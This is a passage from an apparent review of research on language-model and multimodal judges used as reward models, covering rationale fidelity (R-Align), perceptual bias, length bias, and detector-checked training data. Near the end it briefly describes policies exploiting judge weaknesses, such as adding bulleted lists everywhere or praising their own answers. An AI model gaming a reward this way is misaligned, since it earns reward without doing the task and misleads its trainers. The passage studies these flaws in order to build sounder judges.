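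Judges trained on reasons were also more accurate than judges trained only on verdicts. On JudgeBench, the 14B judge scored 79.1% with reasons and 70.0% without them, and the 30B judge scored 82.0% and 75.7%. A policy trained with rewards from the 30B judge scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a model-graded benchmark, when the judge had been trained on reasons, and 62.0% when it had not. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the difference was only 2 points, with overlapping error ranges. The verdict-only judges never received the experts' reasons, so the extra human feedback could explain some of these gains.

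Rewarding the judge only for its reasoning also failed. The judge began to give verdicts inconsistent with that reasoning, because the verdict no longer affected its reward. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

### R-Align

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, ask whether poor reasons also lead to poor policies. They define spurious correctness as the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose rationale misses the decisive reason. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference rationale for each text pair, based on the human label or the annotators' comments, and then checks whether the judge's rationale identifies the same decisive factors. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and a matching rationale:

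fidelity = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

Two judges with nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3 differ greatly on this measure:

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

The researchers used each judge to train the same 8B policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got worse on the test benchmarks while the other improved.

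Across seven judges, fidelity on HelpSteer3 correlates at 0.95 with the average score of the resulting policy, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. But much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B. Without it, the paper's figures give correlations of 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. RRM-32B could also have failed because of position bias, which is severe in the smaller RRM-7B, but the paper doesn't report flip rates.

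The training experiment is better evidence. R-Align rewards a judge only if its verdict is correct and its rationale matches the reference. The table shows the policy's average over eight benchmarks, which was 53.9 before training.

| Judge that supplied the rewards | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Trained with R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

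The 8B judges trained with R-Align and on verdicts alone differ in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on each of three reward benchmarks, yet the policy trained with the R-Align judge scores 2.1 points higher. The judges' rationales differ much more. On HelpSteer3, the rate of spurious correctness is 34.6% for R-Align and 44.6% for verdict-only training. The 14B comparison separates the effect of reasoning from that of accuracy less well, because R-Align also made that judge more accurate, by 3.9 points on one benchmark.

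Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and graded against them, so a judge may score well partly by reasoning as Gemini does. Human annotators checked 53 of its grading decisions and mostly agreed (F1 of 0.90), but all 53 were about rationales from one judge on one dataset. R-Align's training also gives the judge information from a stronger model, which the verdict-only version doesn't get.

Both sets of experiments use text judges. Neither the decline in reasons under verdict-only training nor the link between better reasons and better policies has been shown for multimodal judges.

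### Verdicts that ignore what the judge can see

Multimodal judges can also misread the image, or read it correctly but fail to use that information. To separate these errors, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed a visual detail in a correct answer, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the reasoning plausible. They tested whether the judge preferred the original answer and also asked it directly about the image.

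| Judge | Right verdict | Wrong verdict, image misread | Wrong verdict, image read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge after further training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

More than half of each judge's errors were on pairs where it had answered the direct question correctly. In the cup example, a judge making this kind of error would count two cups when asked but still prefer the answer that counts three. Some correct answers to the direct question could be lucky guesses, so the true share of errors made despite knowing the answer is probably a little lower.

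The further training uses sets of three answers: a correct one, one with a visual error, and one with errors in both the visual details and the reasoning. The reward is higher the closer the judge's ranking is to that order. The training reduced both kinds of error, but the researchers made the test errors in much the same way as the training errors, so the gain may be smaller on mistakes that models make naturally.

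*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tests judges by changing the image instead of the answer. Suppose a written solution misreads a bar in a chart as 50 when it is 40. Redrawing the bar at 50 makes the solution correct, so a judge that uses the chart should change its verdict. Across nine judges on two main datasets, the typical judge responded to only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read.

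That doesn't prove the judges ignore the image, because a judge may fail to detect the edit. Llama-3.2-Vision never changed its verdict in response to the edits on 22 science questions, yet it always detected the planted error when given the original image. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore recommend reporting both tests together. Like the image-shuffling test in *MJ1*, theirs measures whether images affect verdicts, not whether each statement in a rationale is true.

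### Finding flaws in the answers

A judge that can't find mistakes in someone else's reasoning is unlikely to give sound reasons for its own verdict. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces M-JudgeBench, which tests this ability with 3,712 pairs of answers to questions about images.

In 738 of the pairs, both answers reach the correct result, but one contains a planted error in its reasoning. It may misdescribe the image, include a faulty inference, or contain a small slip such as a miscopied digit. Accuracy on these pairs was as follows:

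| Judge | Visual error | Faulty inference | Small slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | 79.8% | 79.0% | 63.1% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 80.2% | 81.1% | 75.8% |
| UnifiedReward | 83.5% | 87.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 90.3% | 95.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.5% |

The two judges trained to write rationales do worse than UnifiedReward, which wasn't trained to write them. They also do worse than Qwen3-VL-8B, which gave its verdicts without written reasoning, though it is a newer model. So training a judge to reason doesn't guarantee that it will inspect reasoning well. But thinking before the verdict can help a strong model. Turning on GLM-4.5V's thinking mode raised its accuracy on small slips from 68.3% to 99.2%.

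Another 1,610 pairs test length bias:

| Judge | Correct short reasoning against wrong long reasoning | Correct long reasoning against wrong short reasoning | Correct bare answer against wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | 44.9% | 62.8% | 5.9% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 57.2% | 48.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 65.2% | 52.0% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 61.2% | 74.5% | 23.3% |

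R1-Reward and Gemini 2.5 Pro do better when the correct answer is long, while the other two do better when it is short. The last column reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as an apparent overwhelming preference for length. Chen and colleagues built these pairs from questions that all the models they used to write answers had got wrong. A judge that can't solve the problem has little basis for choosing a bare answer over a worked solution.

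To reduce the bias, the researchers generated about 13,000 training pairs that combine short and long reasoning with right and wrong results. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 26.2% on the length pairs after supervised training on existing preference data alone, and 44.5% after reinforcement learning that included the new pairs.

M-JudgeBench checks only which answer the judge picks, so a judge that rejects the flawed answer for an invented reason would still get full credit.

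### Using an object detector to check critiques

Developers can check some visual claims with a separate tool. *VL-GENRM* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses an object detector, a model that finds objects in an image, to build training data for a judge. A weak multimodal model writes answers that are likely to contain mistakes. If an answer mentions a lion and the detector finds none, the answer stays in the dataset as a wrong example. A stronger model uses the detector's results to check the remaining answers, and creates new wrong answers by changing the objects in correct ones. It then writes a critique of each answer, again using the detector's results.

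The researchers compared four kinds of training data on VL-RewardBench, using a 7B Qwen model:

| Training data | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without checks | 53.6% | 70.1% | 46.9% | 61.8% |
| Checked pairs | 51.4% | 78.2% | 50.6% | 67.3% |
| Checked pairs with image descriptions | 44.8% | 60.4% | 56.0% | 57.0% |
| Checked pairs with critiques | 54.6% | 78.5% | 62.3% | 70.9% |

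The detector check accounts for nearly all the improvement on hallucinations, while the critiques mainly help with reasoning. Asking the judge to describe the image before giving its verdict made it much worse on hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to visual errors carried over from the model that wrote the descriptions. A critique that focuses on the answer's main error has fewer opportunities to introduce a false detail.

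An object detector can show that a lion is missing from an image, but it can't easily check whether the lion is asleep or whether a geometric argument follows from a diagram. The detector also isn't used after training, so nothing checks the critiques the judge writes then. These results show that better-checked training data improves verdicts, but they don't show that the judge's rationales are free of invented details.

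### Whether a reward needs sound reasons

In reinforcement learning, the policy receives only the reward, so two judges that gave the same verdict on every pair would train the same policy, even if one wrote nonsense in its rationales. BaseReward, which uses a scalar head and gives no reasons, still trained a better policy than R1-Reward. On this view, researchers should measure verdicts and ignore the rationales.

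Khanbayov and Kurban provide some support for this view. They had eight judges choose among several candidate answers about charts. The rate at which judges picked a visually wrong answer ranged from 11% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 71% (Llama-3.2-Vision), and neither of the paper's two measures of image use predicted it. VisualPRM-8B responded to image edits far more often than Claude did, yet it picked a wrong answer 42% of the time. Eight judges are too few to rule out a relationship, but a judge that uses the image more does not necessarily choose better answers.

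Developers measure a judge's verdicts on a fixed benchmark, but the policy keeps producing new kinds of answers. Suppose that in 80% of benchmark pairs only the better answer has a bulleted list, and in the rest only the worse answer does. A judge that always picks the answer with the list scores 80%, but its accuracy falls to 50% once the policy has learned to put a list in every answer. Unlike the benchmark score, the judge's rationales could have revealed this problem before training began. Policies that praise their own answers exploit a similar weakness.

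The objection is therefore correct about verdicts on the answers the policy writes, but benchmark accuracy is an imperfect guide to those verdicts. R-Align's 8B experiment suggests that rationales add useful information, at least for text. A more direct check is to collect human labels on the policy's answers during training and compare them with the judge's verdicts. This also works for scalar heads, and it would detect a judge whose written reasons look sound but don't determine its verdicts.
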